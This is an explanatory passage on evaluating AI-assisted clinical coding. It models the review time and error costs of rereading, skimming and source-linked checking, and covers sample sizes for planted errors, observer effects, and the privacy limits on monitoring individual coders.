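The most realistic planted errors are the software's own mistakes, collected during a pilot. Even with these, the measured detection rate may be higher than the rate for real errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found 79% of the real items testers tried to smuggle through, and a higher share of the items whose images were inserted into X-ray scans.

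### Total seconds per letter

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of letters carry a wrong suggestion, correcting one takes 60 seconds, and an error left in the record costs 1,800 seconds (half an hour) of later work. Coders never change a correct suggestion. Let p be the share of letters with a wrong suggestion, d the detection rate, and L the later work caused by each missed error. The total for an assisted letter is then

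**T_check + p × d × T_fix + p × (1 − d) × L**

A coder working without AI suggestions takes 240 seconds per letter and leaves 3% of letters wrong. The table compares this baseline with three ways of reviewing AI suggestions. Full rereading takes 200 seconds and catches 90% of wrong suggestions, skimming takes 20 seconds and catches 10%, and source-linked checking takes 80 seconds and catches 80%.

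| Method | Coding or checking (s) | Correcting (s) | Later work (s) | Total (s) | Letters left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided coding | 240 | – | 0.03 × 1,800 = 54 | 294 | 3% |
| Full rereading | 200 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 16.2 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,800 = 54 | 270.2 | 3% |
| Skimming | 20 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 1,800 = 486 | 507.8 | 27% |
| Source-linked checking | 80 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 14.4 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,800 = 108 | 202.4 | 6% |

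Skimming has the highest total time because 27% of letters later cause half an hour of work for someone else. A manager who saw only the time log would still choose it, because it takes only about 22 seconds of the reviewer's time, including corrections. Source-linked checking has the lowest total time, even though it leaves twice as many letters wrong as unaided coding.

Missing codes could erase that advantage. The example counts only wrong suggestions, and a source link can't point to a diagnosis that the software missed. If reviewers using source links also missed a code in an extra 5% of letters, that would add 0.05 × 1,800 = 90 seconds per letter, bringing the total to about 292 seconds, almost the same as unaided coding.

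### Where the ranking changes

The ranking depends on L, the loss from a missed error, measured in seconds. When 30% of letters carry a wrong suggestion, the total per letter is 21.8 + 0.27L seconds for skimming and 94.4 + 0.06L seconds for source-linked checking. The two totals are equal when 0.21L = 72.6, or L = 346 seconds, and source-linked checking has the lower total above that value. The other thresholds are calculated the same way.

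| What varies | Cheapest at low values | Cheapest in the middle | Cheapest at high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed error (30% of letters wrong) | Skimming, below 346 s | Source-linked checking | Full rereading, above 4,060 s |
| Share of letters with a wrong suggestion (1,800 s per missed error) | Skimming, below 4.9% | Source-linked checking | Unaided coding, above 52% |

The clinic could also accept every suggestion unread. If this takes no reviewer time, the expected loss is p × L per letter, which is lower than with source-linked checking when a missed error loses less than 393 seconds or when fewer than 5.7% of letters carry a wrong suggestion. Accepting unread is also better than skimming wherever skimming would otherwise be the best option, so skimming is never the best choice in this example. These thresholds assume that the detection rate stays the same, but people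 may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

The 80 seconds for source-linked checking isn't necessarily the best choice either. *Counting the Bandages* models checking as a search in which every extra second has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. If 80 seconds is enough to find 80% of errors, the average time to find one is 80 / ln 5, or about 50 seconds. The checking time that gives the lowest total is then

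**50 × ln(p × (L − T_fix) / 50) ≈ 117 seconds**

Reviewers would then catch about 90% of the errors and leave 2.9% of letters wrong, slightly fewer than unaided coders. The total would fall to about 185 seconds. Real detection may not follow this curve, so the clinic shouldn't set a 117-second rule. But the calculation suggests a clinic with a good source-linked screen could still be rushing its reviewers.

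### Harm that staff time leaves out

Source-linked checking saves about 92 seconds per letter compared with unaided coding, after counting the later work. Over 10,000 letters, it saves about 254 hours of staff time but leaves 600 letters wrong instead of 300.

*Counting the Bandages* reports how much coding time avoiding an error would have to be worth to change the decision, rather than setting that value itself. In this example, source-linked checking saves 145.6 seconds of coding time per letter but leaves 0.03 more errors. It is therefore worthwhile as long as avoiding one error is worth less than 145.6 / 0.03 = 4,853 seconds of coding time, or about 81 minutes.

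This figure is useful for errors that mainly create office work, but much less useful for a missing cancer code that leads to a missed follow-up appointment. Staff might add the code in two minutes, but that time doesn't measure how the delay affected the patient. Raising the average cost of an error doesn't solve this, because a few disastrous errors could go unnoticed among hundreds of trivial ones.

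The clinic should therefore list the most serious errors before the study starts and set a separate limit for each. For example, it could reject any method that misses more cancers or drug allergies than unaided coding, however much time the method saves. A clinician, ideally working with patients, should set these limits rather than the coding manager, who benefits from the time saved.

### How many letters and planted errors?

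If coders catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, either side of 70%. If half of the planted errors are wrong codes and half are missing ones, each type has 50 cases and its interval widens to about 13 points either side. To measure both rates to within about 9 points, a clinic needs 200 planted errors.

Suppose none of the 300 recoded entries in one arm contains a serious error. The 3/n rule of thumb then puts the upper limit for the serious error rate at 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce no serious errors in 300 entries only about 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. The University of York's statistics guide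 *single event* uses a stricter two-sided interval, which gives an upper limit of 1.2%.

Comparing the arms takes more recoding. With 300 letters from each, the difference between 6% and 3% left wrong has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points. At 1,800 seconds per error, that margin equals about 60 seconds per letter, so the estimated saving of 92 seconds could be anywhere from about 32 to 151 seconds. The clinic could conclude that source-linked checking saves time overall, but not that it leaves more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, it would need to recode about 750 letters from each arm, which takes 100 hours.

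These calculations treat every letter as independent, but results from the same coder tend to be alike. Suppose each of the five coders sees 20 of the 100 planted errors, and 5% of the variation in detection comes from differences between coders. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, which widens the interval from ±9 percentage points to about ±12.5.

*Bridging the experience gap*, a study in which 48 anaesthetists each judged 20 cases, uses a mixed-effects model to allow for differences between people and between cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* adds small-sample corrections because it had only 20 trainee doctors. Five coders are too few for either method to work well. The clinic can learn how the software affects these coders, but it can't assume other clinics would get the same result.

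### Practice, and knowing that someone is watching

Coders need time to get used to the software, so the ten weeks should start after about two weeks of practice. Because the computer randomises letters throughout the study, general improvement helps both arms. But only the assisted arm gains from familiarity with the software, so the clinic should also plot the time saved each week. In the oncology trial, an early saving of almost ten minutes per chart had disappeared by the end.

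Coders could also become worse at unaided coding, which would make the software look better by comparison. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy. After AI assistance was introduced, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of unassisted procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the reason. Still, a clinic that adopts the software could keep sending a small share of letters to unaided coding, to keep coders in practice and provide an up-to-date baseline.

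People may also check more carefully when they know they are being studied. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to measure this. Twelve found at least some significant evidence of an effect, but the studies differed so much that its size remains uncertain. *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* found no sign that hospital staff socialised less at the start of an observation, but this check would miss an effect that lasted throughout.

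Random assignment doesn't fully solve this problem. Coders know the study is about the software, so they may make a special effort on the assisted letters. If the clinic has logs from before it announced the study, it can check whether coders started opening more source passages after the announcement. It can also keep measuring for months, because extra effort is harder to sustain over that time.

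Coders may also check less if the clinic understates the software's error rate. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures when told that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may react differently, but the clinic should give coders the error rate from its own pilot rather than the supplier's claim.

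### Why individual scores are risky

Twenty planted errors per coder are too few to rank the coders reliably. If five coders each caught 70% of errors in the long run, their best and worst scores would still differ by an average of about 24 percentage points by chance.

Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats it takes to distinguish better airport screeners from worse ones. About 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took an average of 214 planted threats. A coder who received two planted errors a week would need about two years to see 214. Coding errors may need more or fewer than airport threats, but 20 planted errors per coder are very unlikely to be enough.

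Scores can also change behaviour for the worse. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results. A coder penalised for missed errors could start rejecting every slightly doubtful suggestion, including many correct ones.

In the UK, data protection law also limits how the clinic can monitor staff. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the national regulator, says that employers must tell staff about monitoring and can rarely justify doing it secretly. The guidance doesn't discuss planted errors, but the clinic could reasonably tell staff that some letters will contain them without saying which. The clinic should also consult staff or their union and assess the privacy risks before it starts.

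The ICO warns against "function creep", where an employer gradually uses data for purposes it didn't originally intend. A clinic that collects review times to evaluate software shouldn't later use them in appraisals without a new legal justification. Staff should be able to see and challenge their results, because logs can be misleading. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer judges staff by the time they spend in a case system, but some of them do part of their work outside it because of adjustments for their needs. A coder who prints long letters to read them could easily be misjudged in the same way.

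It is probably safest to show each coder the errors they missed privately and give managers only the team's results. If the clinic suspects that one coder is accepting everything unread, it can recode more of that person's letters and talk to them before drawing a conclusion.
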